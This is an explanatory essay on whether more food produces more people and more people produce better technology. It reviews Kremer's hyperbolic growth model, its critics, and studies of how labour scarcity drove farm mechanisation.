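The figures don't show that fertiliser caused half the world's population to exist, because that would require an estimate of how many people there would have been if nobody had invented it. Without fertiliser, farmers might have cleared more land or grown more beans and clover, and people might have eaten less meat. The figures also don't show whether cheaper food led families to have more children, or whether the population grew for other reasons, such as better medicine, and farmers used fertiliser to keep up.

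The yearly figures are even weaker evidence of cause. For the years after 2008, Our World in Data assumes that the share stays at 48%, so the number of people "fed by fertiliser" rises whenever the population does. Nunn and Qian could separate cause from dependence by comparing countries that were suited to potatoes with countries that were not, but a single percentage for the whole world doesn't allow that comparison.

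### Better seeds and slower population growth

The Green Revolution allows that comparison. From the 1960s, international research centres bred high-yielding varieties of wheat, rice, maize and, later, other crops for developing countries. The new seeds often responded better to fertiliser than traditional ones, so the fertiliser estimates include some of the same harvests.

Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, first compare yields of 16 crops before and after breeders released the first high-yielding variety, using crops without such varieties as controls. Yields followed the same trend as the controls before the release, but were 9% higher ten years after it and 75% higher after forty. The paper then uses the crops each country grew in the early 1960s to calculate how much it stood to gain. Countries that grew mostly rice or wheat gained earlier and more than those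 that grew mostly sorghum or cassava. Since international centres did most of the initial breeding and farmers could share the seeds, these gains did not depend much on a country's own research or prospects. By 2010 the new varieties had raised yields by 44% in the average country, not counting gains from moving land and labour to the improved crops.

Gollin and colleagues find that population grew more slowly in the countries that gained most from the Green Revolution, the opposite of what a Malthusian would expect. They estimate that without the Green Revolution, the developing world's population would have grown by 2.3% a year between 1964 and 2010 instead of 1.9%. They also estimate that a ten-year delay would have left the developing world with 223 million more people in 2010, about 4% more, and 17% lower income per person.

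Better seeds saved lives. In a country where half the workers were in farming, a 1% increase in yields reduced adult mortality by about 0.5% and infant mortality by about twice as much. Lower mortality alone would have increased the population, but births fell by more than enough to offset it, and migration did not change. People also became better educated, which is consistent with parents choosing to have fewer children and invest more in each. The smaller number of dependent children accounts for about a fifth of the gain in income per person.

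The population result is less secure than the result for yields. Countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize already had faster population growth than others before 1965, and the pattern reversed only in the 1980s. They may have been at a different stage of the demographic transition. When Gollin and colleagues control for earlier population growth, the initial difference disappears and the negative effect becomes slightly stronger. However, the effect is largest in rice-growing countries, several of which, including China, began strong campaigns for smaller families in the same period. Controlling for population growth before 1965 would not remove the influence of these later campaigns. The evidence against a Malthusian response is therefore stronger than the evidence that better seeds themselves reduced births.

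### When the link held

More food led to more people in farming societies from antiquity until at least the nineteenth century. The best evidence is the population density of countries before 1500 and the spread of the potato after 1700. Even then, population growth probably did not absorb all the gains from more food, since the potato also made people taller and cities larger.

Higher productivity stopped increasing the population at different times in different places. Nunn and Qian end their study in 1900 because they expect later data to mix countries where higher productivity still increased the population with countries where it had begun to reduce it. They cite the economist Oded Galor, who dates the change to the end of the nineteenth century in Europe and the late twentieth century in Asia and Latin America. As of 2005, he did not think it had happened in Africa.

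## Do more people produce better tools?

Kremer argues that more people produce better tools, because a larger population has more potential inventors and their ideas are non-rival. He combines this link with the Malthusian equilibrium to model the whole population loop, and finds that the larger the population is, the faster it grows.

### Kremer's model

Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. If each person adds g to the growth rate of everyone's technology (A), a population of L gives

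growth rate of A = g × L

In a Malthusian economy, 1% better technology supports 1/γ% more people, where γ is land's share of output. The population therefore grows at the rate

growth rate of L = (g/γ) × L

This is the simplest case of hyperbolic growth. A population that starts at L₀ reaches, after t years,

L = 1 / (1/L₀ − (g/γ) × t)

and this formula goes to infinity when t = γ/(g × L₀).

Kremer estimates from historical data that g/γ is about 0.52% a year for each billion people. If land's share is one third, a billion people improve technology by about 0.17% a year, which is enough to support 0.52% more people. At 0.52% per billion people, the population would take 95 years to grow from one billion to two billion, and 48 years to reach four billion from there. It actually reached two billion around 1930 and four billion in the mid-1970s.

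### When ideas become harder to find

The simple model assumes that a given number of people improve technology by the same percentage each year, however advanced it already is. Kremer also considers a more general version, which he takes from Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = g × L^λ / A^d

The exponent d measures diminishing returns to research, or how fast new ideas become harder to find as ideas accumulate. The exponent λ measures how the rate of new ideas changes with the number of people looking for them. It is below 1 if people duplicate one another's inventions, and above 1 if a larger population lets them exchange more ideas and specialise. The simple model has λ = 1 and d = 0.

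Technology in a Malthusian economy is proportional to L^γ, so substituting for A makes the population's growth rate proportional to

L^(λ − γd)

If λ = 1, d = 1 and land's share γ is one third, the exponent is 2/3, so doubling the population raises its growth rate by 59% instead of 100%. Growth is still hyperbolic because a modest improvement in technology supports many more inventors. Growth stops accelerating only if γd is at least as large as λ.

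Kremer calculates that technology could have accelerated without population growth only if d were about −3, which would mean that past ideas make new ones much easier to find. Each doubling of technology would then raise its growth rate eightfold. He rejects this explanation because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such acceleration. He combines the long history of population with modern growth rates to estimate that λ = 1.2 and d = 0.6.

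### Population and its growth rate

Kremer first tests the model with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. He compares the growth rate in each period with the population at its start. Each additional billion people is associated with 0.524 percentage points more growth a year, and the fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the simple model requires. Population size accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gives more weight to longer periods. When he estimates the exponent on population instead of assuming it is 1, he gets values between 0.9 and 1.4.

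The table compares some of his figures with strictly proportional growth, at 0.524% a year per billion people.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate | Growth per year if proportional to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.139% | 0.026% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.189% | 0.139% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.249% | 0.223% |
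| 1700 | 610 | 0.332% | 0.320% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.575% | 0.472% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.831% | 0.852% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The fit is good between 1500 and 1900, but the population of 5000 BC grew about 13 times as fast as proportionality implies. Such errors barely affect the regression, because all the early growth rates are tiny in absolute terms. Kremer suggests that early populations may also have grown because people were settling new land. If the early figures are right, the population rose about 600-fold between 5000 BC and 1960 while its growth rate rose about 60-fold, which implies an exponent of roughly 0.64 rather than 1.

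Random errors in the data would make the relationship harder to find. If historians underestimate the population in one year, growth from that year to the next looks too fast, so a small population appears to precede rapid growth. Kremer also finds a positive relationship in three other sets of population estimates.

More basically, the regression cannot show why population and its growth rate rose together. A quantity that only increases over time, such as the date, explains almost none of the pattern, but another quantity that accelerated might explain it as well as population does. Kremer therefore needs a test in which different populations start with similar technology and cannot learn from one another.

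### Regions separated by rising seas

The end of the last ice age provided something close to this test. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If each region's initial population was proportional to its land area, the largest regions should have made the most technological progress by 1500, when Europeans were beginning to reconnect them.

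Kremer finds exactly this order. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars. Hunter-gatherers in mainland Australia used boomerangs and polished stone tools, which Tasmania lacked. The Tasmanians had even lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology did not depend on population, the chance of the four surviving regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

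Kremer also calculates the population density that his simple model implies for 1500. He assumes that every region started with the same density and chooses g/γ to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | Actual people per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
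| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly gives Australia and Tasmania similar densities, because neither population was large enough to accelerate much. But its density for the Americas is far too low, even compared with a population estimate at the low end of the range. Matching the Old World also requires each person to be about six times as inventive as in the regression. Kremer attributes part of these gaps to differences in land quality and to uncertainty about the initial populations.

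The ranking is stronger evidence than the regression that population affects technology, but it rests on only five regions. Land area may also have mattered for other reasons. The Old World had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, which Ashraf and Galor found to be an important influence on when farming began. This advantage could have produced both better technology and more people. The loss of tools in Tasmania is harder to explain this way, and suggests that a very small population can struggle even to preserve what it knows.

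### Why the largest countries did not always lead

According to Kremer's figures, China had 330 million people in 1800 and Europe had 180 million, yet the Industrial Revolution began in Europe. If more people produce better tools, why did it not begin in China?

Kremer's first answer is that countries can use one another's ideas, so a country's technology does not depend only on its own population. He gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use technology that was mostly invented elsewhere. The relevant population is everyone who can exchange ideas, even after long delays. For most of history, that included nearly all of Europe and Asia.

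His second answer is that poverty may make people less inventive. Suppose a country's population doubles because families want more children, not because its technology has improved. With land's share at one third, income per person falls by 21%. Total invention falls only if this makes each person less than half as likely to invent something, so inventiveness would have to rise faster than the cube of income. If production also depends on capital and land's share is only a tenth, inventiveness would have to rise faster than the seventh power of income.

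Kremer argues that even if poverty has a strong effect on invention, it does not weaken the loop over long periods. In his model, the world's population grows because technology has improved, so a larger population is no poorer than the smaller one before it. Differences in institutions can make one country more inventive than another for centuries, but he expects their effects to average out over thousands of years.

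These answers make the model compatible with China's history, but they also weaken it. If ideas spread across Eurasia and inventiveness varies between countries, the model predicts roughly when technology should accelerate but not where, so the history of individual countries can do little to confirm or refute it. If institutions explain why Europe led, they may also explain much of the acceleration.

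### People, past ideas and rewards for inventors

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, estimates how much of the acceleration came from institutions. He simulates the world economy in 25-year steps from 25,000 BC. People divide their time between work and raising children, and some workers look for new ideas instead of producing goods. The share of workers looking for ideas equals the share of output that inventors receive, through patents, prizes, patronage or ordinary profits protected by property rights. He sets λ at 0.75, because people sometimes discover the same thing twice, and d at 0.5.

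Jones first holds the inventors' share at 0.5% of output throughout history. The simulation still produces thousands of years of very slow growth, followed by something like an industrial revolution. The loop between people and ideas can therefore cause a take-off by itself if ideas accumulate fast enough to overcome the shortage of land. This requires λ/d to exceed γ, the same condition that makes growth accelerate in Kremer's general model.

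However, this simulation overestimates the population for most of history. Jones therefore chooses a different inventors' share for each period so that the simulated population matches the historical one. When the population stagnated or fell, as during the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, he sets the share to zero and lowers productivity instead.

In this version, people produce about 110,000 times as many ideas a year in the twentieth century as in the period after 25,000 BC. Jones divides the increase into three factors, which multiply together:

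- The larger population raises the flow of ideas 108-fold.
- The larger stock of existing ideas raises it about fourfold.
- Better rewards for inventors raise it 245-fold.

Rewards contribute most to the increase in the flow of ideas, but only because of the last century. Up to 1900, population and rewards each raise the flow a little under 40-fold. Over the whole period, population still accounts for 40% of the increase and rewards for 47%, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. If the inventors' share had stayed at its nineteenth-century level of 0.4%, the simulated take-off would have come more than 300 years later.

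Jones infers these shares from population growth, and sets the twentieth-century figure at 5% by assumption, rather than measuring what inventors earned. Anything else that made people more inventive, such as schools, printing or scientific methods, would therefore appear in the simulation as better rewards. The safer conclusion is that population growth alone leaves much of the acceleration unexplained, and that institutions are a plausible reason for the rest.

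A larger population and better rewards for inventors also strengthen each other, because better rewards produce more ideas when more people can respond to them. Jones suggests that earlier civilisations may have begun to grow when they protected inventors' profits and stopped when they withdrew that protection. By the twentieth century, the world had enough people for the same protection to have a much larger effect.

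### Modelling history with random shocks

Kremer's regression treats each period's departure from the trend as a separate error. In history, however, a plague or a lucky invention also changes what happens afterwards, because it alters the size of the population that produces the next ideas. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses a branch of mathematics common in finance to let such shocks accumulate. He models gross world product, which is the output of the whole world, as

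growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is output, s sets the strength of the feedback and δ is a constant rate of growth or decay. The important number is B. Apart from the shocks, growth is exponential if B is zero and tends to be hyperbolic if B is positive.

Roodman estimates B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05) using data from 10,000 BC to 2019. Doubling world output therefore raises the feedback part of its growth rate by about 46%. Jones's chosen values of λ and d imply a similar exponent of 0.58 in a purely Malthusian economy. Roodman also applies his method to world population and again finds an exponent of about 0.5, whereas Kremer's comparable estimate was 1.03. The lower exponent still implies that growth accelerates, but substantially more slowly.

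Roodman uses the fitted model to simulate thousands of alternative histories from 10,000 BC, and the timing of the take-off varies widely. In one, the economy explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it has still not done so by AD 5000. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. When he starts the simulations in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

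The date depends on the data and on how Roodman treats them. Raising or lowering the uncertain early figures moves it only between 2043 and 2050. With another economist's series, which ends in 2000, the median date is 2022, which has already passed. When the model begins a million years ago, humanity has only about a 2% chance of ever taking off, which suggests that a single equation cannot describe the whole period.

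Roodman also checks how well the model predicts each stage of history from earlier data alone. World output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations based on data up to 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was again unusually high compared with the simulations. Since 1990, it has been unusually low. If the model were correct, high and low results would be scattered at random. Instead they come in long runs, which means that the Industrial Revolution was more abrupt than the earlier trend implied and that recent growth has been slower.

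Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. He points out that the time innovations take to spread is enough to prevent this, and that the model ignores natural resources. When he adds slowly renewing resources that production uses up, simulated output accelerates and then collapses to zero. He concludes that an economy with this kind of feedback is unstable and could grow very rapidly or shrink.

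### One acceleration or several jumps?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that there is very little evidence for a long hyperbolic trend. Growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth explains the data at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does. His main objection is that the early figures are too unreliable to distinguish between the two. As far as he can determine, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

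Kremer took most of his figures up to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They based their later estimates partly on Roman and Chinese censuses, but had to rely on archaeology and anthropology for the period before 200 BC. Roodman quotes their defence: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Studies that use world output have much the same problem. Most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, so economists estimate early output largely by multiplying population by a nearly constant income per person.

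The population estimate for AD 1 is particularly important because it affects whether growth appears to accelerate afterwards. With the 170 million in Kremer's main series, the population grew by 0.037% a year over the previous 10,000 years and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If the true figure was 50% higher, at 255 million, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and the acceleration disappears. An error that large is quite possible, since another series Kremer uses, by the demographer John Durand, puts the population at about 300 million.

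Garfinkel also estimated the exponent using only data up to 1700 and found a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, so the data do not rule out exponential growth. Roodman replies that what matters is whether the exponent is above zero, not whether it equals 1 as in Kremer's simple model. Most of Garfinkel's range is above zero, so the result is better evidence that the early data are uninformative than that growth did not accelerate.

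The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use, but thinks they were only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. Growth accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and a model with a few fixed growth rates fits that period badly. Garfinkel answers that growth would also rise gradually during a single transition, because industry took time to spread. He adds that part of the population growth after 1500 came from American crops such as potatoes and maize. Nunn and Qian's estimates of the potato's effect support this.

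They also disagree about what caused growth before 1500. Garfinkel thinks that farming populations grew mainly because people cleared land, acquired more draft animals and spread existing crops, and that new inventions mattered less than in Kremer's model. Many economists have built models with one structural change. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, describes one by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott in which production at first depends heavily on land. Once technology is good enough, firms can profitably switch to methods that need much less land, and growth rises. Davidson accepts that such changes took place, and that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to 1500, but thinks the loop between people and ideas was also important.

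*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides two million years of world output into three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and under industry it would eventually double every 6.3 years. The shift to farming was fairly sudden, and the shift to industry was much more gradual. The model's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola.

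Hanson's model does better in the comparison partly because it has more adjustable numbers, including separate growth rates and a setting for how sudden each transition was. Christiano objects that such a model should fit better even if the true process is one continuous, irregular acceleration. Hanson's model has also done poorly since he published it. It implied that industrial growth would overtake the older kind around 2020 and that output would then double in less than 15 years, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000.

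Roodman is open to the idea that growth rises in jumps, since his model does not predict the Industrial Revolution. But he points out that nobody has a simple theory of when jumps happen, and that a series of jumps need not make future growth steadier. Hanson calculates that if the next jump resembled the last two, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. Two past transitions are very little evidence for such a forecast, and they do not show that growth must jump again.

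## Are new machines prompted by plentiful people or by scarce labour?

Kremer's count of potential inventors leaves out the farmers and manufacturers who decide whether to use an invention. Population growth enlarges the market, which makes invention more profitable. But it also lowers wages, and a farmer who can hire ten men cheaply has little reason to buy a machine that replaces them.

Both effects appear in American farm patents. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, counts patents for harvesting machinery by crop between 1948 and 1985. Inventors patented more for crops with a larger total value, as expected if larger markets encourage invention. They also patented more for crops that had suddenly lost many of their workers.

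### Crowded land and harder work

Boserup argued in 1965 that crowding itself improves farming. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, notes that she drew on evidence from Southeast Asia and Western Europe.

The argument depends on fallow, the years in which a field rests between crops. In a thinly settled forest, a family can burn a patch of trees, grow food in the ash for two years and then let the trees grow back for twenty. Fire clears the ground and kills most weeds, so an axe and a digging stick are enough. But the family has crops on only 2/22, or 9%, of its land at any time. When the population grows, the fallow has to shorten. With two years of crops and two of rest, half the land is in use. Grass now grows back instead of trees, and farmers need a plough to break its roots. They also need manure for the soil and fodder for the animals that pull the plough.

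Each step produces more food from the same territory, but often less food per hour of work, so farmers who know about ploughs and manure may sensibly ignore them until land runs short. Boserup's farmers mostly take up methods that already exist, and may work more for the same amount of food. These changes can support a larger population without making anyone richer. In Kremer's model, by contrast, a larger population produces new ideas.

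Birchenall doubts that larger populations led to better technology, and compares sub-Saharan Africa with the Americas up to 1500. Both regions had few plants and animals that people could domesticate. According to Birchenall, Africa's farming population was larger and grew faster, but its technology was no more advanced and it had fewer cities. The comparison is weak evidence against Boserup, because it covers only two regions and the number of cities is a poor measure of how intensively people farmed.

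### Invention directed at the scarce input

In 1932, the economist John Hicks proposed that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. In 1962, the historian H. J. Habakkuk used a similar idea to explain why American manufacturers adopted machines faster than British ones in the nineteenth century. Americans could find land of their own to farm, so factories had to pay high wages to attract workers. This explanation is known as the Habakkuk hypothesis.

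Robert Allen makes a related argument about eighteenth-century Britain, where wages were high and coal was cheap. Machines that burned coal and saved labour therefore became profitable there first. Joel Mokyr replies that British wages were high because British workers were unusually productive, so their labour was not expensive for what it produced. Mokyr and his co-authors think that Britain's real advantage was its many skilled mechanics.

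The economist W. E. G. Salter raised a more basic objection to Hicks in 1960. He argued that a firm gains as much from saving a pound of rent as from saving a pound of wages, so high wages give it no reason to focus on saving labour. One answer is that the same percentage saving is worth more on a larger bill. If wages are 60% of a farm's costs and rent is 20%, a method that needs a tenth less labour cuts costs by 6%, while one that needs a tenth less land cuts them by 2%. Higher wages increase labour's share of costs further, unless the farm can easily replace labour with something else.

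Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan applied induced innovation to agriculture by comparing Japan with the United States between 1880 and 1960.

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Land | Labour |
| Main early improvements | Rice varieties that responded well to fertiliser, better irrigation | Reapers, combines, tractors |
| Main early result | More food per hectare | More hectares per worker |
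| Later change | Small machines spread after the Second World War, as workers left for industry | High-yielding corn spread from the 1930s, as fertiliser became cheaper relative to land |

Farm output grew substantially in both countries, although an American farm worker had many times as much land as a Japanese one. The later changes support the theory better than the initial contrast does, because farmers in each country changed their methods when prices there changed. But the two countries differed in many ways besides the price of land. Olmstead and Rhode have shown that nineteenth-century American wheat growers depended on a steady supply of new varieties to resist pests and to farm in colder, drier places. American progress was therefore less purely mechanical than the comparison suggests.

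### Acemoglu's condition

Acemoglu (2009), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, shows that scarce labour encourages technologies that lower labour's marginal product (the extra output from one more worker) and discourages technologies that raise it. He calls technologies that lower it "strongly labor saving".

Suppose a village has 20 acres of wheat and no other land. Each person can harvest one acre by hand, and an acre yields 5 sacks. The villagers can buy a harvester that brings in 8 acres by itself, or a better seed that raises the yield to 6 sacks an acre without extra work. Either one costs 15 sacks a year.

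| | Village of 20 people | Village of 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest without either | 100 sacks | 60 sacks |
| Gain from the harvester | 0 | 40 |
| Gain from the better seed | 20 | 12 |
| Worth buying at 15 sacks | Seed | Harvester |

In the smaller village, a thirteenth person would add 5 sacks working by hand, 6 with the better seed, and none with the harvester, which already covers the 8 acres that the others cannot reach. Because the harvester lowers the marginal product of labour, it is more valuable where people are scarce. The better seed raises labour's marginal product and so is more valuable where people are plentiful.

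The result also depends on land being scarce. If the larger village could clear new fields, its 20 people and the harvester could harvest 28 acres. The machine would then be worth 40 sacks there too.

Many growth models rule out the harvester's case by assumption. In Kremer's formula, technology multiplies total output, so a 10% improvement also raises the marginal product of labour by 10%. With land's share at one third, doubling the population makes a 10% improvement worth 59% more. Such models imply that more people always make better technology more valuable, but only because they assume that every improvement works like the better seed.

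### The navy and the threshing machine

Wages alone are poor evidence of whether scarce labour leads to new machines, because machines also affect wages. Economists therefore look for events that removed workers for reasons unrelated to local farming.

*Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2026) studies Britain's wars with France between 1793 and 1815, when more than 10% of men served in the armed forces. At the time, threshing, which separates grain from the stalks, took up about half of all work on English farms from November to March. Andrew Meikle had invented a threshing machine in 1786. It eventually did the job with a tenth of the workers, according to the University of St.Gallen's *How the first industrial country fought its way to riches* (2026), an interview with Caprettini. But early machines were expensive and unreliable, and at first farmers used them mainly in northern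 England, where farm wages were higher.

The study uses crew records to find where sailors came from, and newspaper advertisements for farm sales to find where farmers had machines. An earlier draft by Voth and colleagues describes 4,875 machines of ten types. Seven types, including threshers and horse-drawn rakes, replaced manual work. The other three, such as turnip cutters, created extra work because they prepared animal feed, a task farms had hardly done before. If recruitment simply took place in richer or more enterprising districts, both groups of machines should have been common there.

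Recruiters might still have preferred places that were already changing. Voth and colleagues therefore compare places by how close they were to deep water. The navy's largest ships anchored in about 15 metres of water and sent small boats ashore to find men, at least half of whom served against their will. Among places within 15 km of the coast, those closer to deep water lost more men than others equally far from the shore. Deep water did not affect army recruitment or the location of the main commercial ports.

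In Norfolk, for example, the district of Smithdon was 2.4 km from deep water, and neighbouring Clackclose was 39 km from it. Each had about 1,000 people, mostly farm workers. The navy recruited in Smithdon but not in Clackclose, and Smithdon ended up with 14 labour-saving machines, while Clackclose had seven.

Caprettini finds in *Where have all the workers gone?* that, across the whole coast, a doubling of naval recruitment led to one extra labour-saving machine. An increase in recruitment of one standard deviation (roughly the typical difference between a district and the average) raised the number of these machines by 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on other machines.

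The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. A simple comparison of recruitment and machines gives an effect of only about 0.2 standard deviations. Voth and colleagues attribute most of the difference between this and the estimate based on sea depth to poor records, since they have crew lists for only about a third of the ships and precise origins for about 30% of the sailors on them. Such gaps make the effect look smaller in a simple comparison. Using sea depth can correct for this, but only if deep water affected machines through recruitment alone.

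Recruitment was also more strongly associated with labour-saving machines where at least two craftsmen had trained in trades such as clockmaking or mill building, and where farmers had a local bank. Scarce labour gave farmers a reason to want a machine, but somebody had to build it, repair it and lend the money for it. Allen's and Mokyr's explanations of the Industrial Revolution are therefore compatible.

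Farmers kept the machines after the war. Between 1841 and 1872, counties that had adopted more threshers also sent more productive ones to agricultural competitions, which suggests that people improved the design by using it. A temporary shortage of labour can therefore have a lasting effect on technology. The shortage also did lasting harm to the men who came home, many of whom could not find work. In the Swing riots of 1830–32, farm workers smashed threshing machines.

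### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927, the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places. White planters controlled many of the refugee camps and forced Black refugees to work, often by violence. Many Black families then left for other states, including some in the North, despite the planters' efforts to keep them.

*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compares flooded and unflooded counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen by about 14% in flooded counties relative to the others. By 1940, the flooded counties' farm machinery was worth 46% to 81% more than it would have been without the flood, and they had 2.6 to 4.1 times as many tractors. But tractors were rare in the region, so the lower tractor estimate amounts to only about one extra tractor for every 25 farms.

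By 1930, the value of machinery had only recovered from the flood, and the gap opened during the following decade. If farmers had simply been replacing destroyed equipment, investment should have jumped straight after the flood and then returned to normal. Farmers also bought mules and horses at first, which they would be unlikely to do if they were using the disaster to modernise. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which did not flood, showed no similar change.

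The total population of the flooded counties barely changed, because white workers moved in, but the planters had lost their cheap workers. Laws and the threat of violence had made it hard for Black workers to leave, so planters could pay them less than they might have earned elsewhere. A large population discourages machines only if it keeps labour cheap, and in the Delta cheap labour depended on coercion as well as population size.

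Yields of cotton and corn hardly changed, as one would expect from labour-saving machines. But by 1940, farmland in the flooded counties had grown by 22% to 32% relative to unflooded counties. Like the larger village with new fields to clear, the flooded counties could use machines to cultivate more land as well as to replace workers.

### The end of the Bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964, the Bracero programme allowed Mexicans to work temporarily on American farms. The US government ended it partly to raise the wages of American farm workers. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) compare states that had depended on the Mexican workers to different degrees. They find no detectable effect on farm wages or employment, although almost half a million people could no longer come.

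Theory predicts that wages would have risen if farmers had kept the same methods and crops, but the evidence rules out that rise. Clemens and colleagues conclude that farmers changed what they grew and adopted methods that needed less labour. A farmer who stops growing a crop avoids the shortage without any new machine, so the missing wage rise does not measure how much technology changed.

San's patent study examines invention more directly. In 1964, foreign workers did 55% of the seasonal work on lettuce but only 2% on tobacco. After the programme ended, patents for harvesting machinery rose sharply for the crops that had depended most on foreign workers, relative to other crops, and were still higher more than 15 years later. Patents also rose more for the tasks that took the most labour, as Acemoglu's condition implies.

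Some crops might have been easier to mechanise anyway. San checks for this by comparing crops that use similar technology, and by using each crop's distance from Mexico to predict its dependence on Mexican workers, with similar results. But the study covers only 16 crops, and a patent does not show that farmers bought the machine. The study is still better evidence about invention than the naval and flood studies, which mainly show farmers adopting machines that already existed.

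Neither the flood nor the end of the Bracero programme seems to have made landowners richer. Land values in the flooded counties did not jump, and farm values fell in the American counties that had relied most on Braceros. This makes sense if the old methods cost least while labour was cheap. Once workers became scarce, machines were the best remaining choice, and new inventions made up for only part of the loss.

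San also applies the result to AI. If automation makes labour more plentiful or lowers wages, it weakens the incentive to automate further. Automation could then slow itself down, unless the price of machines falls faster than wages.

### Fewer people or fewer young workers?

Franck (2024), in *Labor scarcity, technology adoption and innovation*, compares areas of France where the cholera epidemics of 1832, 1849 and 1854 killed more people with areas where they killed fewer. Cholera deaths did not depend on whether new machines suited local work, and the paper uses summer temperatures to isolate the effect of the disease. Where more people died, agriculture soon adopted and invented more technology, but industry adopted less.

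The split fits Acemoglu's condition if farm machines replaced workers while factory machines needed more people to run them. Franck's explanation rests instead on the finding that people acquired more skills where labour was scarce. This could have helped farming and held back industry if new farm methods needed skilled workers and factories relied on unskilled ones. Either way, the same shortage of people can encourage new technology in one part of an economy and discourage it in another.

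Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, look for the effect of scarce labour in whole countries since 1950. According to the Stone Center's summary of the research, *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), a birth rate lower by one birth per 100 people is associated with 22% higher output per working-age adult 40 years later. One birth per 100 people is about half the worldwide fall since 1950. Countries and American regions with lower birth rates also produced more labour-saving patents.

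Deaths in the Second World War help to separate the effects of a population's size from those of its age. Civilian deaths shrank populations without changing their age structure much, and countries that suffered more of them later had lower output per person. Military deaths mostly removed young men, and countries that suffered more of them later had higher output per person. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that firms adopt labour-saving technology because young workers are scarce, not because the population is small.

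The economics blogger Noah Smith is not convinced. The main result for countries is no longer statistically significant once the study allows for differences in education, urbanisation and region. Within the United States, cities such as Boston and San Francisco may have grown because talented people and new industries moved there, not because earlier birth rates were low. Smith adds that fewer people means fewer customers and fewer researchers. The naval and Bracero studies give more convincing evidence of cause, because they compare places or crops that lost workers for reasons unrelated to how fast they were already growing.

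### What a growing population encourages

These experiments do not contradict Kremer, because they all compare places that share the same ideas. A farmer in Smithdon could buy a threshing machine invented by a Scottish engineer, even though Smithdon had lost many of its young men. If the whole world had fewer people, it would have fewer inventors as well as more expensive labour. No study of districts or crops can measure the combined effect, because a local shortage of workers hardly changes the world's supply of ideas.

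Within that shared supply of ideas, a growing population on limited land favours tools that make extra workers more useful, such as potatoes, irrigation and seeds that respond to fertiliser. It discourages tools that mainly replace workers, such as threshing machines and cotton pickers. The population loop therefore tends to produce land-saving tools that feed more people and to delay labour-saving tools that make each worker more productive.

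The tractor belongs partly to both groups. On existing fields it replaced workers, which lowered the marginal product of labour. But it also freed the land that had fed horses, and more land per worker raises the marginal product.

Kremer's formula, with land's share at one third, gives a rough estimate of how tractors changed what an extra worker added to output. Tractors raised it by freeing cropland for other uses and lowered it by doing work that people would have done. American farms in 1954 used about 6 million full-time workers, and tractors had increased the cropland available for other uses by about 30%. If tractors did the work of 1.72 million people, Olmstead and Rhode's lower bound, the two effects almost exactly cancel. If they replaced all 6.1 million people who left farming between 1910 and 1954, as Steckel and White's method implies, an extra worker would have added about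 14% less than without tractors.

The tractor looks more labour-saving than this calculation suggests once food prices are included, because larger harvests lowered prices and so reduced the value of an extra farm worker. Rising wages also hastened the final switch from horses to tractors in the 1940s, which is consistent with tractors saving labour. More people on American farms would probably have delayed that switch, even though a more crowded country would have had greater use for the land that tractors freed.

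## Why did richer countries stop turning output into people?

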